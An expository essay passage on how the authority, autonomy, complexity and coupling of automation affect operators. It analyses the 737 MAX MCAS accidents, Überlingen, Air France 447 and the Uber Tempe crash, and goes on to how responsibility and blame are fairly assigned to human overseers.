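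Complexity and coupling are the least clearly distinct of the four properties. The link from the Turkish Airlines 737's altimeter to its autothrottle is an example of coupling, but it also adds complexity because it is one more condition that determines what the autothrottle does. One could reasonably count such links under complexity and use "coupling" only for lack of slack. Lack of slack is separate from complexity, because a pilot who knows exactly what a fault will do may still have no time to stop it.

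### Seven systems compared

Three of the systems in the table below come from aviation and have appeared already. The other four need a short description.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS, warns airline pilots about other aircraft. El Español's *La IA que quiere jubilar a los controladores aéreos* (2026) explains that aircraft with working transponders exchange signals automatically and independently of air traffic control. If two of them get dangerously close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed.

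Automatic ground-collision avoidance, fitted to F-16 fighters and other aircraft, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot doesn't begin to recover in time, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre. Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in cars when the driver fails to brake for an obstacle.

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. Many newer pumps also contain a library of dose limits, only some of which the nurse can override.

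The ratings are judgements made for this comparison, as no instrument exists to measure these properties. Authority is high if the machine can overrule a person who cannot cancel its action, medium if it has wide scope or can oppose a person to a limited extent, and low otherwise. Autonomy is high if the machine runs for a long time and starts new actions, and medium if it does only one of these. Coupling is high if effects spread widely and leave little time, and medium if only one is true. Complexity is a rougher estimate of how much the operator must know to predict what the machine will do.

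| System | Authority | Autonomy | Complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude-hold autopilot | Low: one narrow job, and the pilot can disconnect it | Medium: runs for hours but starts nothing new | Low: one target and one main measurement | Low: few links, and usually time to correct an error in cruise |
| Flight management system | Medium: can direct most of the flight, but the pilot can disconnect it | High: runs for hours and changes targets along the route | High: many modes, stored restrictions and automatic changes | Medium: many links, but often minutes to correct an entry |
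| Envelope protection with hard limits | High: blocks inputs, and the pilot cannot cancel it in normal operation | Medium: acts without a request, but briefly | Medium: few limits, but faults change which ones apply | High: shares sensors with other systems and acts at once |
| TCAS advisories | Low: cannot move the controls | Medium: starts alerts without a request, but briefly | Medium: elaborate calculations, but few possible instructions | High: affects two aircraft and leaves seconds to respond |
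| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Medium: takes the controls, but the pilot can cancel it | Medium: starts a recovery without a request, but briefly | Medium: one manoeuvre, but its timing depends on terrain and flight path | Medium: few links, but almost no time |
| Automatic emergency braking | Medium: brakes without consent, but the driver can usually override it | Medium: starts braking without a request, but briefly | High: depends on how software classifies objects, which drivers cannot easily predict | Medium: few links, but almost no time |
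| Infusion pump with dose limits | Medium: can refuse a dose, but the nurse can stop the pump | Medium: runs for hours but normally only follows its settings | Medium: several modes, units and limits | Medium: few links, but some drugs leave little time |

The autonomy ratings are nearly all the same, which is a weakness of the rating. The altitude-hold autopilot and the infusion pump are rated medium because they run for a long time, whereas emergency braking is rated medium because it acts without being asked. A nurse using the pump therefore has to remember an old setting, while a driver has to cope with sudden braking. The medium ratings for coupling hide a similar difference, because the flight management system gets its rating for its many links and emergency braking gets its rating for its lack of time. Four properties are therefore not enough to distinguish these systems for some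 purposes.

The ratings also depend on the operator's condition. Ground-collision avoidance has medium authority because the pilot can cancel it, but fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns. The system then has complete control of the aircraft, which is one of the main reasons for installing it.

### What one property changes for the operator

Pairs of systems that are alike in most respects show more clearly what each property demands of a person.

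Automatic ground-collision avoidance has more authority than the older ground-proximity warning. Both detect that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but the older system only warns the pilot to pull up, and the pilot has to react correctly and in time. The automatic system pulls the aircraft up itself, so the pilot has to know when it will take over and how to cancel it. False alarms also become more serious, because an unnecessary pull-up could throw a fighter into another aircraft in its formation, whereas a false warning is a distraction.

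The same infusion pump can have more or less autonomy depending on how it is used. A nurse who sets it to run for ten minutes can stay beside the patient. If she sets it to run for twelve hours, a colleague will inherit the setting, and the patient's condition may change enough to make the original dose wrong.

Letting a drug pump accept a second unit makes it more complex but barely changes its authority, autonomy or coupling. Suppose a drug comes at a strength of 2 milligrams per millilitre and the patient needs 10 milligrams an hour. If the pump accepts only millilitres an hour, the nurse always enters 5. If it also accepts milligrams an hour, the correct number is 5 or 10 depending on the setting, so she has to check the unit as well as the number. If she enters 10 while the pump is set to millilitres, the patient gets 20 milligrams an hour, twice the intended dose.

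TCAS shows the effect of coupling. When two aircraft converge and one has a transponder but no TCAS, only the other crew gets an advisory. If both have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who then does the opposite of the advisory moves into the other aircraft's escape path.

### An advisory that pilots must follow

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision avoidance system (TCAS) told them to climb, while the Boeing's TCAS told its crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

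International procedures now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule is so strict because the two aircraft's manoeuvres are coupled, and each crew can rely on the other's manoeuvre only if both follow their advisories.

The obligation makes TCAS hard to rate for authority. The system cannot move the controls, so its authority as a machine is low. The FAA distinguishes control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, which calculates and presents information, and an ordinary TCAS fits better in the second group. But pilots have only about five seconds to start responding and usually cannot check the advice in that time, so in practice they may have little more choice than if the aircraft flew the manoeuvre itself.

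On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, following much the same path as a pilot would. A pilot flying by hand can reject a dangerous advisory by not moving the controls, but when the autopilot is flying, the pilot has to notice the problem and intervene before the manoeuvre has gone too far.

Keeping the machine's authority at "low" for an ordinary TCAS and recording the pilot's duty to obey separately therefore makes sense. The duty comes from regulators, who can change it without altering the equipment. It also doesn't change who is legally responsible. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports on a talk in which Pritchett noted that under US rules the pilot in command is responsible for the flight, however much automation is in use.

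### Why the properties tend to rise together

None of the seven systems is high on all four properties. The flight management system has the most autonomy, and envelope protection has the most authority. But an airliner has both, along with TCAS and an autothrottle, and the pilots have to supervise all of them.

When designers increase one property, they often increase others. A machine that runs longer meets more situations, so designers add modes and conditions to handle them. Those conditions need measurements, often from sensors that other systems also use. This adds complexity and coupling, even if the designers only wanted more autonomy.

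Protective systems combine the properties for another reason, which is that they must act when people have no time to. Designers therefore let the machine act on its own and give it substantial power, then add conditions to stop it from acting at the wrong moment. Each condition makes an unwanted action less likely, but it also adds to what the operator must know to explain an action that has occurred.

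This is only a tendency. The railway brake has great authority but has stayed simple because its job is narrow and its designers needed only one condition.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, combined the properties in a single function. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS was meant to make the 737 MAX pitch and feel like the previous model, on which the MAX's certification was based. The MAX had larger engines further forward on the wing, which made the nose rise more readily when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down.

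MCAS took the angle between the wings and the oncoming air from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. It could activate when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and that sensor gave a high reading. Each activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which took a little over nine seconds. MCAS stopped if the pilots used the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high.

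Pilots could counter MCAS with their trim switches, although some accounts claim they could not trim fast enough. With the flaps up, the switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, at about 0.2 degrees per second, so undoing a full activation took 12.5 seconds. But MCAS did not run while the pilots were trimming, so they could restore the balance each time by pressing the switch for long enough, as one of the captains did many times.

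Pulling back on the control column was less effective than pilots had reason to expect. Barshi and colleagues describe a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the trim motor when the pilot moves the column against the direction of trim. The switch worked if the autopilot was wrongly pushing the nose down, but Boeing designed it to be disabled whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to operate while the pilot was pulling back. A pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabilizer therefore could not predict whether pulling back would stop it. The researchers compare this to a mode error.

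Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall. The same faulty sensor then also triggered alerts about disagreements in airspeed and altitude and about the feel of the controls.

The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding. They then retracted the flaps, not knowing that this armed MCAS. When the nose went down, the captain extended the flaps slightly and trimmed the aircraft. Barshi and colleagues point out that MCAS would not have activated again if the flaps had stayed out. But somebody retracted them, and the transcript of the cockpit recording contains no discussion of doing so.

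The captain countered 21 MCAS activations, each time returning the stabilizer to a position where the aircraft could climb. He never mentioned the trim to the first officer, and may not have been fully aware of how much he was using it. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed too little after each further activation, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, trimmed by hand and completed the flight to Jakarta. They did not know about MCAS either, so a crew could survive the fault without understanding its source, although this crew also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help them think about it.

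Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Boeing had described the remedy to airlines after the first crash, and Barshi and colleagues write that the crew supposedly knew about MCAS. The left sensor again gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down after the flaps came up. The crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches.

But the stabilizer was still out of position, and with the electric motor off the crew had to move it with a hand wheel. The engines had stayed at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on and made two brief inputs. About five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft entered a dive from which they could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

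### How the properties compounded

On the Lion Air flight, coupling spread one false reading across several displays and warnings, which gave the crew good reasons to investigate airspeed instead of trim. Complexity then made the aircraft's response to the column hard to interpret. MCAS kept acting autonomously, so the captain had to keep correcting it while he looked for the cause. It had enough authority over the stabilizer that the aircraft was lost after a few of the first officer's corrections were too weak.

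The Ethiopian crew had more information than the crew in the first accident, but less usable control. They had the authority to switch off the electric trim, but doing so left them with a hand wheel that did not work well enough at that speed. Knowing about MCAS also did not recover the time and altitude they had lost. Boeing's failure to tell pilots about MCAS therefore helps explain the first accident much better than the second.

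Human factors researchers describe automation like this as wrong, strong and silent. Its action suits the situation its sensors indicate but not the real one (wrong), it has the authority to carry that action through (strong), and it gives operators little indication of what it is doing (silent). *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines that cannot detect whether their model of the world fits the real one.

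The phrase describes MCAS well, but it leaves out how hard MCAS was to stop. A system can be wrong, strong and silent and still do little harm if one obvious switch puts everything back where it was. The cutout switches stopped MCAS but didn't undo what it had already done. Disconnecting the autopilots at Nagoya likewise left the stabilizer out of position.

### An ordinary error with an ordinary fix?

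A simpler reading of these accidents is that Boeing let a powerful function depend on one sensor, which engineers have long known how to avoid. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now activates only once for each high reading, and it can no longer move the stabilizer farther than the pilot can counteract with the column alone. In November 2020, the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again with these and other changes.

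The US National Transportation Safety Board, commenting on the Ethiopian investigation, agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but said that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. The evening flight to Jakarta also suggests that the fault was survivable.

This reading explains the repair well, but it is weaker on why competent engineers allowed the error. The same Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS movement without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. Because Boeing assessed the function largely on its own, the test pilots did not face the shaking column and other alerts that the crews did, and the tests left out the effects of coupling.

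*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* argues that automation can perform as designed and still cause safety events when the interface does not show the automation's state and targets, whether its data are valid, or how to intervene. This closely describes the Lion Air flight. It explains the Ethiopian flight less well, because no display would have made the hand wheel easier to turn.

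Woods and Sarter asked in 1998 whether problems with cockpit automation were a few flaws to fix in otherwise outstanding designs or evidence of something deeper. The MAX accidents alone cannot settle this. The Nagoya and Turkish Airlines crashes had a similar structure but involved different equipment, which suggests that repairing one component will not prevent the next accident of this kind. But these four accidents were picked for their resemblance, so the pattern they share is weak evidence. A better test would examine more events in a consistent way.

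### Eighteen events re-examined

Rayo and colleagues attempted this in 2025 with *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Woods, summarising their work, calls the method automation-centred process tracing. Process tracing reconstructs an event step by step. In this version, the researchers follow how mismatches develop between the human and machine roles and the actual situation, and how people or machines resolve them.

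The Lion Air flight can illustrate such a mismatch. Soon after the flaps came up, the aircraft was flying normally, but MCAS was responding to a sensor reading that indicated a dangerously high angle of attack, and the crew were dealing with what looked like unreliable airspeed. An ordinary list of errors would include a bad sensor and an unfinished checklist. Comparing the aircraft's actual state with MCAS's input and the crew's understanding also shows why the crew's response did not address what MCAS was doing.

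Several of the study's findings concern authority. Automated systems sometimes constrained, counteracted or overruled crews trying to resolve a worsening situation, and crews could be unsure who or what controlled a function. Other findings concern coupling. Links between systems spread isolated failures, and hidden links could turn supposedly redundant equipment into a single point of failure, as with the Turkish Airlines altimeters.

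Complexity mainly affects diagnosis. As the automation became more complex, crews had more trouble working out what was misbehaving, and large numbers of alerts could hide the important signs. The study also found that one automated system could compensate for another's misbehaviour until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from. This finding involves more than one property, because the compensation requires authority, continues without a request, and conceals a problem that began in a different system.

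Woods also reports a broader theme, that adding automation with high authority and high autonomy makes the dependencies between systems worse. This fits the reasons why the properties tend to rise together, but it does not independently confirm them, because Rayo and Woods are colleagues at Ohio State University and work within the same theory. Woods's summary also does not list the eighteen events or explain how the researchers chose them.

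The larger problem is that all eighteen events were incidents or accidents. Suppose crews were confused about the automation in nine of them. Confusion would be strongly associated with trouble if it occurred on one uneventful flight in a hundred, but not if it occurred on half of them. A sample with no uneventful flights cannot show which is true, or how often automation helped. Despite the study's title, the six main findings in Woods's summary all describe ways in which automation hindered.

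The study can establish that certain mechanisms occur. One well-documented case is enough to show that a hidden link can defeat a backup, and designers can look for such links without knowing how common they are.

Perez Gago (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger collection of cases, using final investigation reports from around the world for 2000 to 2024 to analyse pilots' responses to system failures. Delayed or subtle signs of failure and unexpected dependencies between systems made it harder for crews to understand what was happening. Pilots' responses had improved for relatively simple systems, but gaps remained for functionally complex ones. This comparison is more informative than a list of accidents, but it includes only events serious enough for an official investigation.

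Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, drew on 496 less serious incidents reported to NASA. He notes that pilots mostly rate automation positively and that accident rates are falling, but that automation can add to mental workload and reduce awareness in critical situations. In data on normal flights, the Volpe Center found that pilots regularly deal with malfunctions and systems that do not work as expected. Most such events therefore never become accidents, and a study of accidents will miss most of the cases in which people and machines coped.

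*An Analysis of the Role of Safety Nets in the National Airspace*, by Geuther and Ancel, instead reviewed incident reports with good outcomes to see how last lines of defence had worked. That sample can reveal help that accident studies miss, but it leaves out cases where the defences failed and an accident followed. It also depends on somebody noticing the event, and nobody may notice when envelope protection prevents a stall. Ground-collision avoidance leaves better evidence, because engineers can use the recorded flight path to calculate whether the aircraft would have hit the ground without it.

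## What the operator can be held responsible for

Investigators often find that an operator's action or omission helped cause an accident, as they did in the Nagoya and Royal Majesty accidents. But an operator who helped cause an accident may not deserve blame for it, because they may have had no fair chance of preventing it.

### Responsibility for a task and for an outcome

Responsibility for a task is a duty that someone assigns beforehand. For example, the officer on watch is responsible for checking the ship's position. Responsibility for an outcome comes afterwards, when a person deserves blame for what happened, or is liable for it and must pay damages or face punishment.

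An officer who skips every position check has failed in the task even if the ship arrives safely. If a nurse checks an infusion pump exactly as her hospital requires and a hidden software fault still harms the patient, she has done her task. Liability can also exist without blame. In many countries, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it was not careless.

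*Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) looks at how automation might work alongside the crews of nuclear power plants. It points out that people can give a machine the authority to act but always keep the responsibility themselves, and that the machine has no concern for the consequences of its actions. The operator may therefore have to answer for the results of work the machine did.

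### Power, knowledge and time

The argument that automation can make it unfair to blame the operator has four premises:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, the knowledge to see that they needed to act, and the time to do so.
2. A machine with the authority to block or overrule the operator can remove the power.
3. Complexity and coupling can erode the knowledge.
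4. Autonomy can take away the time, because a machine that acts unprompted may have gone a long way before anyone notices, and so can tight coupling.

If these premises are true, operators can fairly answer for less as the four properties increase, even if their duties stay the same.

The first premise needs a qualification. If a pilot doesn't know what to do in an emergency because they skipped a training course, that ignorance is their own fault. It is fair to blame them for skipping the course, and perhaps for what followed.

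The other premises describe effects that the properties can have but do not always have. The Royal Majesty's navigation system was highly autonomous, but the ship's officers had about 33 hours to notice the error, and they had the means to check their position and take over the steering. Their poor training on the equipment partly excuses them, but comparing two sources of position is ordinary seamanship.

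A system's complexity is a better excuse for failing to diagnose a fault than for failing to notice its effects. The crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 could not have known that a faulty altimeter would affect the autothrottle. But they could have added thrust without knowing why the aircraft was slowing. They only needed to notice its speed, which was on the displays in front of them.

Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, describes another gap, in which an operator may understand the situation accurately but be unsure whether they have permission to act. Her example is an invented control room for driverless mining trucks, where the operators don't know when to step in and when to let the system resolve a problem itself. The scenario shows that an override button gives operators little power if they expect trouble for pressing it, though it is not evidence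 of how often operators face this uncertainty.

### Watching as fast as the machine can fail

People who answer for a machine's results have to monitor it often enough, and in enough detail, to intervene as fast as it can go wrong. In the worst case, a fault begins just after the operator has looked away, so the operator will not see it until the next check. The operator can prevent the harm only if:

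time between checks + time to understand and correct the fault ≤ time from the fault to unavoidable harm

Suppose a fault becomes irreversible after 30 seconds, and the operator needs 12 seconds to understand and correct it. The operator must then check the machine at least every 18 seconds. If the fault instead becomes irreversible after 10 seconds, no schedule of checks is frequent enough, so blaming the operator for inattention makes no sense.

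On flight 1951, the stall warning came 24 seconds after the speed fell below the selected value. A pilot who looked at the speed every 10 seconds would have seen the drop at least 14 seconds before the warning. The crew could therefore, in principle, have monitored the speed adequately, although they were busy with the landing checklist.

For each kind of failure, designers can ask in advance whether a person could detect it from the information available and then have time to recover. On many modern airliners, computers control the engines so completely that pilots cannot take over in flight. The pilots' main chance to avoid a fault in these computers is to notice a problem before departure and refuse to take off. It is reasonable to hold them responsible for that check, but not for a software error that appears over the ocean.

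Companies often promote automation as a way to eliminate human error. But if the operator has to catch every failure, a machine failure can become the human error of not disconnecting the machine soon enough.

### The double bind

In his 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods described the responsibility-authority double bind of people who use expert systems, programs that give specialist advice. He imagined a program that prompts the user for data, works on the problem by itself and presents a solution. The user can accept or reject the solution and remains responsible for the outcome.

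In principle, this user has the authority to overrule the program, but Woods expected users to fall into one of two habits instead of judging each solution on its merits. Some would accept every solution because the consequences of wrongly overriding the program were too serious. Others would reject every solution and look for reasons to call the program unreliable.

Woods contrasted consulting a program with consulting a human specialist. People usually hand a specialist both the authority and the responsibility, so a specialist who takes on a case becomes the main problem solver. A program takes over much of the authority, but the user remains responsible.

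In their 1994 report, Woods and colleagues list the ways such a user can look wrong afterwards. The user may reject correct advice or follow mistaken advice. A user who rightly distrusts bad advice may still fail to solve the problem without it.

Any doctor who asks a colleague for an opinion faces the same three risks, so the risks alone don't make a double bind. But the doctor can question the colleague and examine the patient. The user of Woods's imaginary program has only supplied the data it required, and may have no good way to tell sound advice from bad.

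Woods and colleagues call the evidence on splitting authority from responsibility "limited but consistent" and summarise two investigations. In the first, Hirschhorn studied a nuclear power plant whose managers required workers to follow written procedures word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and getting permission to change one took a long time. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a bad procedure, or if they followed it and the job failed. Regulators could fine licensed staff personally for errors. Workers coped by developing what Hirschhorn called a covert work system, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

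In the second investigation, Roth and others (1987) studied people working with an expert system much like the one Woods had imagined. Together, the person and the program performed poorly when a problem had unusual complications or when someone had to recover from a mistake in following the program's instructions.

Hirschhorn's study is good evidence that double binds occur and that people find ways around them, but it concerned paper procedures, so a double bind does not require a machine. Roth's study, which did involve a machine, shows that performance suffers when a program controls the problem-solving, but this could happen even if nobody blamed the user for the result. Neither study isolates the effect of holding people responsible for something they cannot control.

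Billings concluded in his 1991 memorandum, which Woods and colleagues quote, that people must keep effective authority if they are to remain responsible for safe operation.

### Matching responsibility to ability

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, extend this principle. They apply four terms to people and machines alike:

- Ability is having the means to do something, including the skill, the tools and the time.
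- Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do.
- Control is actually influencing the situation.
- Responsibility is the duty assigned beforehand and the accountability that follows.

One proposal is that no one should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Control should go to whoever has enough authority and ability, and those who had more control should carry more of the responsibility. The worst mismatch would be a machine that does the whole job while the human keeps all the responsibility.

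Suppose a car drives itself on a motorway, and its manual makes the driver responsible for everything it does. The car approaches a lane closure that it cannot handle and hands back control four seconds before reaching it. The driver needs eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and steer. The driver has full responsibility and authority throughout, but lacks the ability to avoid a crash in those four seconds.

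Giving the driver another override would not solve this problem. The designers could warn the driver earlier, which would increase the driver's ability. They could also keep the car in control, and its manufacturer responsible, until the driver is ready.

Flemisch and colleagues worked on HAVEit, a European research project that built prototypes of highly automated cars and trucks. These vehicles gave up control only after a sign that the driver had taken over, such as pressure on a pedal or the steering wheel. If the driver did not respond, the vehicle brought itself to a safe stop.

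The project deliberately left one mismatch in place, giving the driver more authority than ability in emergencies that developed too fast for a human to react. The automation took control in these emergencies, but the driver could still override it because the liability laws and regulations of the time required that drivers always be able to do so.

The proposal is a design principle, and the researchers did not test whether systems that follow it have fewer accidents. The principle is also hard to apply precisely, because responsibility and ability have no common unit. Designers can compare four seconds of warning with eight seconds of reaction time, but they cannot measure whether a driver has 60% of the responsibility and only 50% of the ability. Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom express responsibility as an exact number before an accident. The principle can still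 help designers find large mismatches like the one at the lane closure.

TU Delft researcher David Abbink, who later wrote with Flemisch on the same subject, says in the university's interview *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* that users need to feel the right level of responsibility and have a realistic chance to intervene.

### The moral crumple zone

The phrase in the interview's title comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that an operator who had only limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen even if nobody intends it.

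Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which remained full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

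Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Later reports pointed to the control room's design and to managers who had cut corners on maintenance. But the presidential commission that described these wider problems wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish's second example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then misled the crew, because it stopped when the angle of the wings to the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning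 returned.

The pilots had the power to recover, since the autopilot was off and the software was no longer protecting against a stall. They also had some time, as more than four minutes passed between the icing and the impact. They misunderstood the situation, partly because of the misleading warning. However, recovering from a stall is a basic flying skill, so the design only partly excuses them. The official French investigation attributed the accident to several factors, including the crew's response, their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. Elish found that American news reports focused on the pilots.

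She also attributes this pattern partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot appears to be the only part that failed. In *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, Woods (2015) describes the same conflict. After an accident, developers say the system performed as designed, while operators ask why it prevented them from doing what they needed to do.

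Elish herself offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A software fault could make the machine deliver radiation while indicating to the technician that it had not. Journalists blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

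Timing is probably only part of the explanation, because the coverage of flight 447 that she quotes appeared in 2012, three years after the crash. The technicians' position differed more clearly, because the machine gave them false information and their only sign of trouble was patients reporting pain.

Her cases show that the public can blame operators for failures the operators only partly controlled. She chose two famous accidents and a handful of headlines, so her cases can't establish how common this is. A stronger test would take many accidents and compare the blame in news coverage with the causes investigators found.

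### How the law assigns responsibility

Under section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary.

On paper, the rule matches authority to responsibility, as Billings wanted. But a legal right to decide does not let the captain override a hard limit in the automation. The rule also makes no exception for a captain who lacks the knowledge or time to act. It does not make the captain solely responsible, however. On US airline flights, for example, the captain and the dispatcher share responsibility for preflight planning.

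The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the design of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

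An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety laws already cover. The Act leaves aircraft, cars and marine equipment largely to their own regulations, so it would not govern most of the systems discussed so far.

These articles cover two of the conditions for fair blame more or less directly. Competence and training give the overseer knowledge, and authority gives them power. The articles do not specify how much time an overseer must have, although a person with two seconds to review each decision could hardly provide effective oversight. The Act places these duties on companies rather than on the overseer, and it does not settle who must compensate the victims if oversight fails.

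US military policy on autonomous weapons focuses more on what happens before use. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) examines a 2012 directive that requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive relies heavily on testing and training as well as on the operator's decision at the time. The US delegation at international talks on such weapons explained that requiring human approval for each strike may not be enough, because an operator who reflexively presses the approval button exercises little or no judgment.

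### Whether operators accepted the risk

One might object that operators knowingly accepted their responsibility. Pilots apply for their licences, are trained and paid for the job's demands, and can refuse to fly an aircraft they consider unsafe. On this view, a captain who takes command has agreed to answer for the result.

A pilot who accepts command takes on duties to stay alert, keep up with training and speak up when something seems wrong. But people can accept only the risks they know about, and the crew in the first 737 MAX crash did not know that MCAS existed. Agreeing to a task also doesn't make it possible, so a signed promise to react within two seconds would not enable a pilot to do it if nobody could react that fast.

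The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a harder case. A test car running Uber's self-driving software hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. An employee sat at the wheel to watch the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed the employee looking down shortly before the crash, and police concluded that she had been streaming a television show.

The driver had agreed to watch the road but did not do so. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The conditions for fair blame were therefore largely met, so she is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

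Her consent does not settle what Uber was responsible for. The company's software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one and seldom checked whether that employee was watching the road. The NTSB named the driver's inattention in the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. People reliably lose concentration when they watch a machine that rarely requires intervention, and an employer can plan for this more easily than a driver can resist it.

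### Whether designers and employers already share liability

The remaining objection is that the law already makes companies share liability with the operator. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, and injured people can sue manufacturers over defective products, as the Therac-25 patients did. If companies pay most of the damages, the operator's position may be less unfair than the double bind makes it seem.

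This is a good objection to the claim that operators bear all the liability. Elish limits her argument to public perceptions of blame and does not analyse liability law in detail. Shared liability also gives companies a financial reason to fix designs that put operators in impossible positions.

Besides being liable for damages after an accident, operators can lose their licences, jobs and reputations, and they can face criminal charges. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family within weeks of the crash in Tempe, and in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

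The difference in outcome shows that the civil and criminal consequences of one accident can fall on different parties. The prosecutors may still have been right, because the driver had neglected a clear duty and it is often hard to show that a company committed a crime. Public blame can also affect who pays because, as Elish points out, people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights against the company that built the machine.

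## What people and machines need to tell each other

Operators who are responsible for a machine's results need to see what it is doing and to change it easily as conditions change. The first requires observability, and the second requires what human factors researchers call directability.

Pilots' questions show where these qualities are missing. In the 1980s the psychologist Earl Wiener found that airline crews who had moved to highly automated aircraft often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Woods and Sarter extended his list with remarks from their own research, such as "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" and "Stop interrupting me while I am busy." Pilots who ask Wiener's three questions need better observability, and a pilot who cannot stop the machine needs directability. The complaint about interruptions shows that more information is not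 always better.

Directability differs from authority. A pilot may have full authority to change the route but still need a minute of typing to do it.

A machine can show clearly what it is doing and still be hard to redirect. A car's navigation system, for example, may display the whole route but make the driver tap a dozen times to avoid one road. A washing machine with a cancel button and no display has the opposite problem. It is easy to stop, but its owner cannot tell whether the drum is full of water.

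### Why available data can be hard to observe

Data that is on board can still be very hard to observe, partly because the screen is small. A flight management computer stores far more than it can show at once, which Olson calls the keyhole property, so pilots reading one page cannot see the others.

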